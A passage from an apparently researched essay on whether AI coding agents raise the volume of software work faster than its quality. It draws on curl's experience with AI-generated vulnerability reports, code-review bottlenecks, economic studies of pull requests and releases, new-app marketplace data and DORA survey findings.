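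The practitioners say that polished code makes this worse. Reviewers used to treat untidy code as a sign to look harder, but agents write clean, conventional code whether or not it is right, so reviewers may relax. Reviewers with a heavy load also tend to skim, so they learn less about the system and become worse at reviewing the next change. But those who distrust generated code read it more closely and catch more faults. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that agents can make software better or worse, depending on the team's expertise and how it organises review.

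In the GitHub projects they studied, more than half of the agent-written pull requests merged in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, about the same as for human-written ones. This suggests that people became more cautious after an early period of merging agents' work without review.

Agents' pull requests get more independent review than human ones if the developer who started the agent counts as an independent reviewer, but less if that developer counts as the author. The developer was the only person to examine 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, whereas 21.5% of human ones had no independent review. Review counts also don't measure how carefully anyone read the code. Agarwal and colleagues cite another study in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time.

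### The flood of reports at curl

The open-source project curl has dealt with unchecked work for long enough to show how the problem changes as the tools improve. Its software transfers data over the internet and has about thirty billion installations, including in phones and cars. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, publishes detailed accounts of the work. Most of the unchecked submissions were reports of security flaws rather than code, but the problem is the same, because a report can take minutes to generate and someone else has to find out whether it is true. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025), he says that checking a report takes from hours to several days and usually involves several of the seven people on curl's security team.

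For years curl ran a bug bounty that paid people for finding real vulnerabilities. The usual reward was about $500 for a minor vulnerability and nearly $5,000 for a serious one, according to Stenberg's *curl bug-bounty stats*. A reporter who was wrong lost only the time spent on the report. A 1% chance of $500 is worth $5, which is reasonable pay for typing one prompt but far too little for a day of research.

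Some of the AI-generated reports were entirely made up. One in Stenberg's slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) described a crash in a function that did not exist and included invented output from a debugging tool.

| Period | Reports to curl | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| First years of the bounty | 477 in total, about 6 a month | 15.4% |
| 2024 | 86 | About 15% |
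| 2025 | 181 | Lower than in 2024 |
| Spring 2026 | More than one a day | 15% to 16% |
| November 2026, from one AI scan | 45 at once | 11.1% |

The yearly totals come from Stenberg's weekly email of January 2, 2026. LWN, a news site about open-source software, describes several remedies he had already tried. He made reporters declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. The project ended the bounty at the end of January 2026.

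In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that made-up reports, or slop, were no longer a problem, but that reports were arriving at about twice the rate of 2025. The share of reports that were confirmed had recovered to 15% or 16%, and more of the rest described real bugs that had no effect on security. In October, he wrote in *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026) that this high volume of good reports was a much harder challenge than slop.

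Reviewing reports is harder partly because the confirmed share rose only to its old level while the number of reports kept growing. Stenberg's *The pressure* (2026) reported that by May they were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate. At 4.5 times that rate and a confirmed share of 15.5%, the team would get about 60 reports of real vulnerabilities a year and about 330 other reports, up from about 70 others in 2024. Better reports also take longer to assess, because the team can quickly dismiss a made-up function but has to study a plausible attack. Stenberg's slides quote an example from the firm Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, just reviewing them would cost $128,000.

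In November curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email from a free scanning service run by Anthropic. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, says the team confirmed five of them (11.1%). Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one included a proposed "fix" that would have introduced the reported vulnerability. So 41 of the 45 findings identified a real problem, but the AI was bad at distinguishing the problems that mattered, and most had never caused any user trouble. The 11.1% confirmation rate is not strictly comparable with earlier ones, because curl had begun to use a stricter definition of a vulnerability.

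Users still benefited from the reports. By the time of Stenberg's autumn posts, the curl team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026. In a November 14 email, he credited Anthropic with finding a recent high-severity one. None of the flaws curl published between October 2023 and May 2026 had been rated that severe.

Stenberg and his colleagues could have ignored the reports, but he says in *The pressure* that they feel responsible for software they have helped put in so many devices. He was spending almost all his days on security reports, and his wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time. If curl's careful maintainers start to miss serious flaws, it will be because they have run out of time.

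### Why the reports got better

Three explanations are plausible: the end of the rewards, different reporters and better tools.

Ending curl's bounty may have driven away some of the worst reporters, but it is hard to believe that this was the main cause of the improvement. The timing fits, since the bounty closed on February 1 and Stenberg dates the improvement to March, and people who sent in guesses had less reason to bother without the money. But that should have led to fewer reports, and the number doubled. Developers on more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, also told Stenberg that they were seeing the same trend, which curl's rewards can't explain. He calls this an unscientific poll, and people who were getting many reports were probably more likely to answer.

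The quality of AI-assisted reports in 2025 clearly depended on the reporter. On December 13, as curl was preparing to announce three vulnerabilities, Stenberg wrote in an email that people had discovered all three with AI tools. Two of the six reports that arrived that week were plainly slop. Capable tools were already available, but while some people got good results from them, others sent in nonsense, presumably because they hadn't checked it or didn't know how. Stenberg told LWN's audience that the problem was humans more than AI.

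By October 2026 the tools seem to have made up for much of this difference. Stenberg writes in *ignore the slop* that every one of the hundreds of reports from recent months had involved AI to some extent. Some reporters still left everything to AI, including the explanation, which was typically repetitive and hundreds of lines long. These reporters sound no more careful than those of 2025, but most of what they sent was now accurate. AI tools had also become good at building a working demonstration of a flaw, which used to be a difficult part of a reporter's job and now takes a prompt or two. A tool that has to make the attack work will detect if the function does not exist.

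Better tools are therefore the most likely main cause. We could be more certain if someone had followed the same reporters from 2025 into 2026. That would be hard to do, because many reporters use pseudonyms and, as Stenberg notes in *Do excellent vulnerability reports*, most reports come from people who have never sent curl anything before.

If this is right, curl is a case where better tools improved the work of people who don't care. The reports improved because the default quality of the tools did. But the reporters still left the maintainers to decide how serious each problem was and, in most cases, to fix it.

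### Limits on outside contributions

Several projects have responded by restricting what strangers can send them. Ronacher writes that Pi automatically closes pull requests from people its maintainers do not already trust, and sometimes stops accepting outside contributions for a while. The curl project accepted no security reports in July 2026, except from customers with a paid support contract.

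In October curl went further and announced that people should post less serious vulnerabilities publicly, so that anyone could help assess and fix them (Stenberg, 2026, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*). Stenberg admitted it was unfortunate that this gives attackers slightly more time to use a flaw before users have the fix, but he saw no way round it because all the key maintainers felt overloaded.

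Code contributions were becoming a problem too. In an email of October 24, Stenberg described a steep rise over the previous month in pull requests made with AI. Their quality was mixed, and he suspected that some contributors pasted in long AI-written explanations because they did not understand their own changes. The project responded by limiting each contributor to two open pull requests at a time, whether or not they use AI. Its vulnerability disclosure policy also calls for brief explanations "in your own human voice".

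Unlike the declaration that Stenberg tried earlier, the cap works even if contributors lie about using AI. It also partly restores the limit that the effort of writing used to impose. An untested change takes up one of a contributor's two places in the queue, which gives the contributor a reason to avoid careless work. A determined person could still get round the cap with a second account.

Companies can ask for more, since they know who their developers are. Developers in the posts that Baltes and colleagues studied describe teams that refuse to review more than 500 lines at once, make authors review their own work first, or have them walk a colleague through it. A walkthrough makes it hard for authors to submit code they have never read. It also takes up the reviewer's time, so it is little help to a volunteer with hundreds of strangers waiting for a review.

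A rule like Pi's saves the most time but also shuts out careful newcomers, who have had no chance to earn trust. This would have been a loss for curl. Stenberg wrote in an email on November 21 that the project had merged code from more than 200 people in 2026, more than in any previous year, and that five newcomers had each contributed at least ten commits. In another email on December 5, he said AI had clearly given many of these people the help and confidence they needed. He welcomed them, though he was spending more time reviewing their work.

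### Did established developers stop making an effort?

Complaints and one unusual project cannot show whether developers in general have become careless. In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) tested this by comparing 11 measures of the work of 669 developers in 103 projects before and after each developer adopted a coding agent. The hypothesis that agents make developers careless comes from research on automation complacency, the tendency of people who supervise a reliable machine to stop paying attention.

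Awan also followed 228 developers in projects with no agent activity, to separate the effect of adopting agents from the effects of other changes over the same period. If reviewers who adopted agents wrote two fewer comments per pull request than before, and reviewers elsewhere also wrote two fewer, the estimated effect of agents would be zero.

The developers did not put less effort into coding after they adopted agents, and all three measures of testing improved somewhat. The largest change was in their pull request descriptions, which became 76.8% longer. Review became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but this also happened in the projects without agents. Awan attributes the change in review to wider changes in software development.

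This is good evidence against the view that agents make most developers lazy, but weaker evidence that developers have become more careful. Agents readily write tests and long descriptions, so these can increase without extra effort from the developer. The tests may still help users, but the descriptions may be the kind of text that Stenberg complains about having to read.

The control group also doesn't rule out AI as a cause of the laxer reviews. Some of those developers may have used AI tools that left no trace in their projects, or hurried their reviews because they had more AI-written code to deal with elsewhere. Still, the study suggests that avoiding agents isn't enough to keep a project's reviews thorough.

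Awan's results are also compatible with what maintainers say. A before-and-after comparison could include only people who were already working on these projects before they adopted agents. Many of the people who sent work to curl in 2026 had never contributed before, and AI was part of the reason they could. A few of the 669 developers could also have stopped checking their work without changing the average much, and with an agent even a few people can send many pull requests.

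## How much of the extra code becomes released and used software

A pull request does nothing for users until somebody merges it and releases the result. Two teams of economists have measured how much of the extra code from AI tools is released. Demirer and colleagues followed individual developers on GitHub, while Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed companies.

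### From lines of code to releases

Demirer and colleagues combined public GitHub records with Microsoft's internal data on Copilot to study more than 100,000 developers who had adopted an AI tool. They could often date a developer's first use from traces in public projects. For example, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, puts "codex/" at the start of the names it gives its work, and Claude Code reads its instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md.

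They paired each adopter with a developer who never adopted the tool but had opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier. They went back a year because many developers who seem not to use AI may be using it privately. They compared each person's weekly output with that person's average over the 11 weeks before adoption. If an adopter went from four commits a week to eight while the paired developer stayed at four, the estimated gain would be 100%. The table gives the average gains 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, when the initial experimenting was over.

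| What they counted | Autocomplete | Agents, with the developer watching | Agents working alone | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not estimated | 30% |

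The study's best-known figures are 180% more commits, 50% more projects and 30% more releases. They are sums of effects on different people, since the autocomplete users started in 2022 and the agent users in 2025. Pipeline Mag's AI-written article *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026) reports gains of 240% in commits, 80% in projects and again 30% in releases, based on more than 500,000 developers.

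Agents tend to write long-winded code, which inflates the number of lines. That could explain why the gain is smaller in commits than in lines, but not why it keeps shrinking from commits to pull requests and releases. Developers might also have started splitting the same work into smaller commits, which would inflate the number of commits, but the average commit did not get shorter. The gains from autocomplete also shrink, even though developers accept or reject each suggestion.

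These figures are averages of each developer's percentage change, so a developer who goes from one commit a week to three counts as much as one who goes from 100 to 300. The least active quarter of developers made 217% more commits with agents they watched, while the most active quarter made 62% more. Total output therefore rose by a smaller percentage than the averages.

The figures for releases are the least certain. Demirer and colleagues could include only people who had published a release in the weeks before adoption, roughly one adopter in eight, because a percentage gain can't be calculated from zero. This leaves out anyone who published software for the first time with an agent's help. Releases rose by 29% among Claude Code users but hardly changed among users of Codex or of GitHub's own agent for supervised work, though the margins of error are wide.

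Counting releases can also miss growth in how much each one contains. A team that publishes every month will have twelve releases a year however much code it puts into each. The gain in finished software could therefore be larger than 30%, though still much smaller than the gain in lines of code.

### Why the gain shrinks

Economists call the share of a gain that carries over from one step to the next *pass-through*. Demirer and colleagues explain the low pass-through with a model of software production that has six layers: lines, files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases. Each layer combines the output of the one below with effort at that layer, such as reviewing, coordinating and making design decisions.

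Suppose AI multiplies the output of one layer by *A*, and people at the next layer work exactly as much as before. The next layer's output is then multiplied by

[*θ* · *A*^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

The first parameter, *θ*, measures how much a layer's output depends on what it receives from below. If *θ* is 0.5, a 1% increase in what it receives raises its output by about 0.5%. The second, *σ*, is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well extra code can make up for a shortage of human effort. If *σ* is close to zero, the two combine in fixed proportions. For example, a team that needs an hour of review for every change gains nothing from extra changes unless it also finds the extra hours. If *σ* is 1 or more, enough code can make up for any shortage of effort. Demirer and colleagues estimate *σ* at 0.25, so code is a poor substitute for human effort.

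Suppose a team's developers start opening three times as many pull requests while everyone at the next step works the same hours. Let *θ* be 0.5, purely for illustration. With *σ* at 0.25, *ρ* is −3, and 3 to the power of −3 is 1/27, or about 0.037. Half of that plus a half is 0.519. Raising 0.519 to the power of −1/3 gives 1.24, so the team finishes 24% more work. Pull requests rose by 200%, so the pass-through is about 12%.

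Doubling the pull requests would have raised output by 21%. An unlimited supply would have raised it by 26%, because the term containing *A* goes to zero. The team therefore gets most of the possible benefit from the first doubling.

These limits depend heavily on *σ*. If *σ* were 0.5, the formula would become Amdahl's law, and an unlimited supply would double output. With *σ* at 0.75, an unlimited supply would multiply output by eight, and with *σ* at 1 or above, there would be no limit.

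Demirer and colleagues estimated the parameters from autocomplete, because it helps only with writing lines. The best fit was a *θ* of 0.75 and a *σ* of 0.25 at every layer. With these values, the formula predicts that 228% more lines will lead to 54% more files (the measured gain was 51%), 30% more commits (36%), 19% more pull requests (11%), 13% more projects (14%) and 9% more releases (10%). The match is good, but the researchers chose the two parameters to produce it, and they describe the model as highly stylised.

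Agents are a better test of the model because the researchers did not use them to fit it. If watched agents only wrote lines faster, raising the gain in lines from 228% to 741% would increase the predicted gain in releases from 9.1% to 9.4%. The measured gain was 20%. Demirer and colleagues conclude that agents also help at later steps, for instance by summarising a change for its reviewer. Review is closer to release than coding is, so a tool that makes review a little faster could increase releases more than one that cuts the work of writing code to a tenth.

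The model assumes that human effort at the later steps stays fixed, an assumption Demirer and colleagues call a significant simplification. In practice, people who spend less time writing code can spend more time reviewing it. The 26% limit therefore applies to a team that does not reorganise its work.

### The same pattern inside companies

Chen and Stratton could see some of this reorganisation, as well as private code that was unavailable to the GitHub study. Their data come from Jellyfish, whose software shows companies what their engineering teams are doing. The August 2026 version of the study covers 718 firms and about 300 million events, including commits, meetings and progress on assigned tasks, between January 2021 and March 2026.

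Chen and Stratton measured finished work in Jira, a program that many firms use to track tasks. An "issue" in Jira is usually a single task, and it counts as resolved once its code is running in the live product. An "epic" is a whole feature or project. They compared how the numbers of finished issues and epics changed at firms that adopted coding agents early and firms that adopted them later or not at all.

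Agents increased lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. Resolved issues and epics rose slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount. The data ruled out a gain in output of more than 12%. Autocomplete and chat assistants had smaller effects, and only their 9% increase in commits was significant.

*Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) describes a November revision that extended the data to August 2026 and changed several results.

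| Effect of adopting agents | August version, 718 firms | November version, 655 firms |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 30% more | 44% more |
| Pull requests | 23% more | 36% more |
| Resolved issues | No significant change, gains above 12% ruled out | 14% more, of borderline significance |
| Time taken by review | 49% longer | 56% longer |
| Comments per pull request | 35% more | 39% more |

The new estimate for resolved issues is 13.7%, just above the limit in the August version. Agents improved over those five months and firms had more time to get used to them, which could explain the change, but the sample of firms also changed. Either way, the evidence no longer supports the claim that agents give companies more code but no more software. The gain in finished tasks is still less than a third of the gain in lines of code.

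Issues could also have become larger, in which case counting them would understate the gain. Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and found no change in the average predicted time. Jellyfish, commenting on an early version of the study, suggests that engineers may have spent the time they saved on testing, tidying old code or low-risk maintenance. Some of that work would improve internal quality without producing more features.

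### More work, and more of it sent back

Chen and Stratton attribute the missing output to code review. According to Pipeline Mag's summary of the August version, reviewers requested changes to 13% of pull requests before firms adopted agents and about 25% afterward. The pull requests did not get significantly larger.

As a rough calculation, suppose a firm used to open 100 pull requests a month, and reviewers sent back 13 and passed 87 unchanged. With agents, it opens 123. If reviewers send back a quarter of those, about 92 pass unchanged, only 6% more than before. Averages across hundreds of firms may not combine this way, but the result is close to the small gain in finished work that the study found.

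In Chen and Stratton's model, AI can change both the number of pull requests and their quality. If only the number rose, a firm could clear the queue by assigning more reviewers. But each reviewer gets less done if the average pull request is also worse, and Chen and Stratton write that easing the backlog would then require "improvements in the technology itself".

But the quality of a pull request depends on how carefully its author checked the code, as well as on the tool. One author may spend three hours correcting the agent's code, while another may submit it without opening the file. In the checking model above, the first pull request would reach the reviewer with few faults and the second with the tool's default quality. A rise in requested changes could therefore mean that agents write worse code than people do, that authors check less, or both. If authors are checking less, firms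 could improve the quality of pull requests without waiting for better tools.

Reviewers may also have become stricter. A junior engineer told Chen and Stratton that after AI-generated commits caused outages, the employer required a senior engineer to approve any AI-generated code. Only one person could approve changes on the junior engineer's project, and that person could look at the engineer's work about once a week. Such a rule lengthens review even if the code is as good as before.

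Firms seem to have moved people towards review. According to Woodruff, the November version estimates that coding labour fell by 22.7% and review labour rose by 43.4%. It is hard to find more reviewers quickly, because people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews. This fits Naur's view that the knowledge needed to change a program is in its programmers' heads.

Woodruff had written two days earlier that most teams were approving AI code without properly reading it and shipping software that broke more. He withdrew both claims after reading the study. Bug reports per developer had not changed significantly, and the estimate was a slight fall. He now thinks review is overloaded but still working.

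That is a reasonable conclusion for these firms, though Woodruff suspects that companies that pay to analyse their engineering are more disciplined than most. Jira bug reports are also a limited measure of external quality, because they cover only faults that somebody noticed and recorded, such as a double charge, and not undiscovered security flaws.

Chen and Stratton also used their model to project software output over the next five years. If review stays as slow as it is now, output rises by 58% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding does, output rises by 341%. These projections depend on a simplified model. Output would also rise if reviewers worked faster by reading less carefully, but the results for users would be very different.

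### More new apps, but no more early use

A finished program may still have no users. Demirer and colleagues therefore counted new software in four marketplaces: Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store (extensions for Google's browser), and SourceForge (an older site for desktop programs).

| Marketplace | New apps a month, earlier | New apps a month, 2026 | New apps with almost no audience, change during 2025 |
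|---|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000 to 50,000 (2023 to early 2025) | About 100,000 | 79% to 86% |
| Google Play | 42,000 (January 2025) | About 60,000 | Small increase |
| Chrome Web Store | About 5,000 (2023) | About 13,000 | 18% to 31% |
| SourceForge | Little change | Little change | No usage data |

An app counted as having almost no audience if, in its first three months, it got fewer than 10 ratings on Apple's store, 100 downloads on Google Play or 10 downloads on Chrome's store. AI agents may not explain all of the growth. The number of new Chrome extensions was already rising in 2024, before agents were common. On Google Play, the number of new apps had been falling for years, so the growth there was a modest recovery.

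Early use did not grow with the number of apps. Demirer and colleagues added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps collected in their first three months. The totals stayed roughly level on the Apple and Google stores but fell on the Chrome store, where they had already been falling before agents arrived.

The researchers argue from this that consumers have gained little, because total use would have risen if the new apps had included a few big hits or thousands of niche apps with small audiences. They also reject the idea that people switched to apps that suited them better, because a growing share of new apps attracted almost no users.

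The argument against better-suited apps is weaker than the other two, because a smaller share of a larger number can still be more apps. Suppose launches on Apple's store doubled from 40,000 a month to 80,000, while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%. The number of apps with at least this small an audience would rise from 8,400 to 11,200 a month. That increase of 2,800 is only 7% of the extra 40,000 apps, but a few of the people using those 2,800 may have found something better than what they had before.

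It is also unclear why so many of the new apps go unused. They may be poor, because cheap code makes it worthwhile to publish ideas that nobody would have paid a programmer to build, and agents do much less of the user testing and improvement than of the coding. But the apps could also be as good as earlier ones and harder to find, since people's attention and the first page of search results have not grown. Demirer and colleagues say they cannot separate these explanations with their data. They also had barely a year of data since agents became available, and a good app may need longer to attract users.

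Use is also a poor measure of quality. The researchers counted how many people rated an app, not how highly they rated it. An app that exposes its customers' addresses can be very popular until somebody notices, while a reliable app that one person made to manage a family's medicines may need only four users. Many new apps also lacked an audience before agents were common, when nearly four-fifths of those on Apple's store got fewer than ten ratings.

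### Would the adopters have produced more anyway?

Neither study randomly assigned AI tools, so a developer might have started using an agent because a busy month lay ahead, and would have written more code anyway. Demirer and colleagues tried to allow for this by pairing adopters with people who were also active on the matching date. They then repeated the analysis with two products that contain no AI, GitHub Pro (a paid subscription) and Docker (which packages a program so that it runs the same way on any computer).

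Commits jumped after people adopted GitHub Pro or Docker. The increase then faded to nothing for GitHub Pro and settled at about 23% for Docker, compared with 109% for watched agents. Docker may itself make developers more productive, so Demirer and colleagues treat 23% as the most that busy periods could have added. The gain among early Claude Code users also rose sharply after Anthropic released a better model, Opus 4.5, in November 2025, and it is unlikely that they all became busy at the same time.

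Busy periods are also a poor explanation for the shrinking gain, since they should increase releases as well as commits. They matter more for the size of the release effect, because a bias of ten percentage points would halve a gain of 20% but hardly change a gain of 109%. Demirer and colleagues report that GitHub Pro and Docker had much smaller effects than the AI tools at every layer.

Firms may also adopt agents when they expect to grow. Chen and Stratton reply that a firm must gather information, get approval from its security staff and lawyers, and usually run a small trial before buying such a tool. How long this takes varies a lot between firms, for reasons that plausibly have little to do with their growth. Firms that are always slow would not distort the results, because Chen and Stratton compare changes over time. But if a new head of engineering brought in agents and stricter review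 in the same month, the agents would appear to have caused the slower reviews.

*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) may be less open to this objection because it compares firms whose GitHub Copilot contracts came up for review earlier with firms whose contracts came up later. It measures hiring and employment, but the same method could test whether AI increases the amount of finished software.

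### Could careless developers produce these figures?

If writing code had been the main constraint, finished software should have increased roughly in proportion to code. It increased far less in both studies, even in the more favourable November results. This is strong evidence that writing code is not what limits most software work, and it comes from records of what people did rather than surveys of how they spend their week.

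This evidence is much weaker support for the claim about people who do not care about quality. Neither study measured how much developers cared about quality, and developers who lack time, judgement or care could all write three times as much code and release only 24% more software.

Releases may grow more slowly than code partly because developers are careful. Someone who publishes code that nobody has read avoids most of the delay, so their releases could grow almost as fast as their code. If many developers in the GitHub study had worked this way, releases would probably have risen by much more than 20% or 30%.

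Apple's store provides weak evidence of this. One person can make an app without a colleague approving the code, and the number of new apps there at least doubled. But many of the people who made these apps may have checked them thoroughly, and some had probably never made an app before, so the figures are not conclusive.

In their theory, Demirer and colleagues interpret the model's final output as the quality of the released software, because a program is either released or not. That quality determines how much people use the software. But they measured the number of releases, so a project that publishes a hurried version and then three corrections counts as having made four. To learn whether people who use careless developers' software were better off, researchers would need to separate releases that somebody had checked from those that nobody had, and count the faults users encountered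 in each.

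## Whether careful developers and teams gain more than careless ones

Average gains cannot show whether careful people benefit more from AI tools than careless ones. The best-known answer comes from DORA, a research group at Google Cloud that has surveyed software professionals for more than a decade. Google Cloud (2025) says that AI "amplifies what's already there" rather than fixing a team, so strong teams get better and struggling teams' problems get worse. If care is part of what makes a team strong, this implies that AI tools widen the gap between careful and careless teams.

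### DORA's survey

The evidence comes from DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), for which DORA surveyed nearly 5,000 people in June and July 2025 and interviewed another 78 over the preceding year. DORA scored each respondent's AI adoption by how much they relied on AI at work, how often they turned to it when they had a problem to solve, and how much they trusted its output. It then estimated how differently people with high and low scores would answer if they were otherwise alike and worked in similar conditions.

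Two of the outcomes were throughput, which is how quickly and how often a team's changes reach users, and instability, which is how often a release needs urgent repair. If the shop released a new payment page and had to withdraw it that afternoon because it charged people twice, its instability would rise. In DORA's 2024 survey, each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% lower throughput and 7.2% higher instability. In 2025, people who used AI more reported higher throughput but still reported more instability. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget (2025) that he was not surprised, because there is always pressure to move faster and stability comes second.

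DORA found no sign that AI adoption reduced the harm from unstable releases, which were still associated with worse products and more burnout. It was checking some people's argument that instability matters less if a team can repair faults quickly with AI.

DORA tested 15 practices to find out who benefits most from AI, and kept the seven that seemed to change its effect. The table gives one outcome for each practice, as respondents rated it.

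| Practice | Outcome | Effect of AI where the practice was weakest | Where it was strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear policy on using AI | Organisation's performance | None detected | Medium increase |
| Good internal data | Organisation's performance | None detected | Large increase |
| AI tools with access to internal data | Code quality | None detected | Large increase |
| Frequent commits | Individual effectiveness | Medium increase | Large increase |
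| Working in small batches | Product performance | None detected | Medium increase |
| Good internal platform | Organisation's performance | None detected | Large increase |
| Focus on users | Team performance | Large decrease | Small increase |

These results support only half of the amplifier claim. Teams with good practices did report larger benefits, but in six of the seven rows the teams without them reported a smaller benefit or none, rather than harm. People on teams that worked in small batches, one of the good practices, reported a smaller boost to their own effectiveness, perhaps because much of that boost comes from generating a lot of code at once. DORA's model links none of the seven practices to AI's effect on instability, the outcome closest to the faults that users encounter.

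User focus is the closest thing in the survey to a measure of care. DORA measured it by asking how far people agreed that creating value for users was their focus, that users' experience was their top priority, and that focusing on users was key to the success of the business. Teams with very little user focus are the only ones in the table that AI seemed to harm. But "team performance" here means how effective respondents thought their team was and how well it worked together, so a team could score well and still ship faulty software.

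### Why the survey cannot show cause

Suppose two developers use the same tool, but it happens to suit only the first developer's project. The first developer will come to trust the tool, which raises their adoption score, and will probably also report better code. The survey would then link adoption to better code even if neither developer would gain from using the tool more.

Cheerful people may also rate everything highly, including AI, their code and their team. That could explain why AI adoption is correlated with good results overall, but it doesn't so easily explain why the correlation depends on a team's focus on users. A better explanation might be that teams use AI heavily for different reasons. People who think a lot about their users may adopt AI because it helps, while people on another team may adopt it because a manager who only wants more output told them to. If that manager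 also makes the team work badly together, AI will be wrongly blamed for the team's problems.

DORA adjusts for factors that it thinks affect both AI use and the outcomes, but it can't adjust for those its survey didn't ask about, such as a team's manager. It presents its estimates as comparisons and acknowledges the limits of observational data. The survey is also old for this subject. In mid-2025, 61% of respondents never let AI work as an agent with little supervision, so the results mostly reflect the use of chatbots and autocomplete.

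DORA does not seem to have published a new edition of the survey in 2026, but *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (DORA, 2026) repeats the amplifier claim and attributes it to the 2025 research. It adds that most organisations should expect a "J-curve", in which productivity dips after they adopt AI and later rises above its old level, though nobody can predict how deep or long the dip will be. The J-curve makes the amplifier claim harder to test, because a strong team that gets poor results might still be in the dip. DORA also says that when companies see poor returns, the failure "rarely stems from the technology itself". Google sells the technology, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

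### Skill and experience

Other researchers have compared developers by traits that are easier to measure. Schulz's *The productivity impact of coding agents* describes a study of tens of thousands of Cursor users by Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago. Companies merged 39% more pull requests after Cursor's agent became the default. Experienced developers were more likely to plan before coding and seemed to be better at using agents. Schulz was writing for Cursor, the company that makes the tool.

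RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* gives figures that appear to come from the same study. They compare developers one standard deviation apart in work experience, roughly the gap between an average developer and one with more experience than 84% of the others. The more experienced developers were 1.6 percentage points more likely to ask for a plan before any code, which is a small difference. Plushcap's summary of Schulz's post adds that their rate of accepting the agent's code was 6% higher.

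A high acceptance rate among experienced developers doesn't show that they end up with better software. They may give better instructions and so get better code, or they may recognise good code faster. But a developer who accepts everything without reading it would have the highest possible rate.

Less experienced developers often gain more output from AI tools. Junior developers did in the company trials of Copilot, and so did the least active developers in the GitHub study. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) concludes that the gains are mostly in well-defined tasks and among people who know less about the project, while experts can lose time on code they know well.

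Whether this narrows the gap depends on how you measure it. Suppose one developer makes one commit a week and another makes 20. If they had the gains that the GitHub study found for its least and most active quarters (217% and 62%), they would make about 3 and 32. The busier developer would then make about 10 times as many commits as the other, down from 20 times, but the difference between them would grow from 19 commits a week to 29.

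*Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (2026) cites evidence that experienced users of Claude succeed substantially more often than newcomers, and suggests that this could add to existing differences in skill. However, people who have little success with a tool tend to stop using it, so long-term users would look more successful even if nobody improved with practice.

*Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) comes closer to measuring quality. Robotics engineers used an agent on two "focus days" at work, and they did at least as well with it as without AI on both days for only one task. Their inexperience with agents was a major reason. From the first day to the second, solutions made with the agent partly caught up in code quality and readability, but the gap in whether the solutions worked stayed about the same. If that pattern is typical, early practice improves internal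 quality before users notice any difference.

### The state of the code

An agent might also do better in a well-kept project. Viktor Farcic gives a plausible reason in the DevOps Paradox podcast episode *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026). An agent adding a feature reads how the project already does things and produces more of the same, so unreliable tests lead to more unreliable tests.

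In a foreword to the 2025 report, the author Gene Kim describes a pilot at Adidas, which has nearly a thousand developers. Teams that could change and test their part of the software independently, and quickly see the results, became 20% to 30% more productive, as measured by commits, pull requests and the speed of delivering features. Teams whose work was closely tied to the company's central business system gained little or nothing. Teams rarely choose to be tied to such a system, though, and these may have cared about quality just as much as the others.

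The experiments on agents that inherit their own code partly fit Farcic's explanation. They show that broken code holds agents back, but not whether untidy code that works does too. METR's first trial suggests that good code doesn't guarantee a gain, because AI slowed participants down even though their projects had high standards.

### Working habits

How people use agents is a better sign of how much they care about quality than their experience or the tidiness of their code. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) describes a study that observed 19 developers using Cursor. Some gave the agent their whole task, while others divided the task into parts with the agent's help and had it do one part at a time. The main obstacle was that the agent lacked the developers' tacit knowledge. Dividing a task gives a developer more chances to catch a mistake,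 but someone who doesn't care about mistakes might still do it to finish sooner.

*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) surveyed experienced developers about their priorities when they use agents. Qualities of the software, such as correctness and readability, came up in 67 answers, and other things, such as productivity, in 37. The researchers had first prompted people to think about their general goals in developing software, which may have brought quality to mind. People can also say they value quality without acting on it. In the monitoring study from before AI tools, developers overestimated how much they tested, so people surveyed about AI tools may also overstate how often they verify the output.

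How much people check code also depends on where they think it came from. *AIDev* (2026) cites experiments that tracked developers' eye movements and their actions in the code editor. Developers searched and validated more when they knew that AI had written the code. In the checking model, people would do this if they expected AI code to contain more faults, even if they cared no more about the harm from faults.

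Careful habits can also make the benefit of AI look smaller when researchers measure only speed. In an Anthropic study reported by ITPro, some participants generated code and then worked out how it functioned, while others asked the AI to explain the code as they went. Both groups took longer but understood more.

### A careful novice and an indifferent expert

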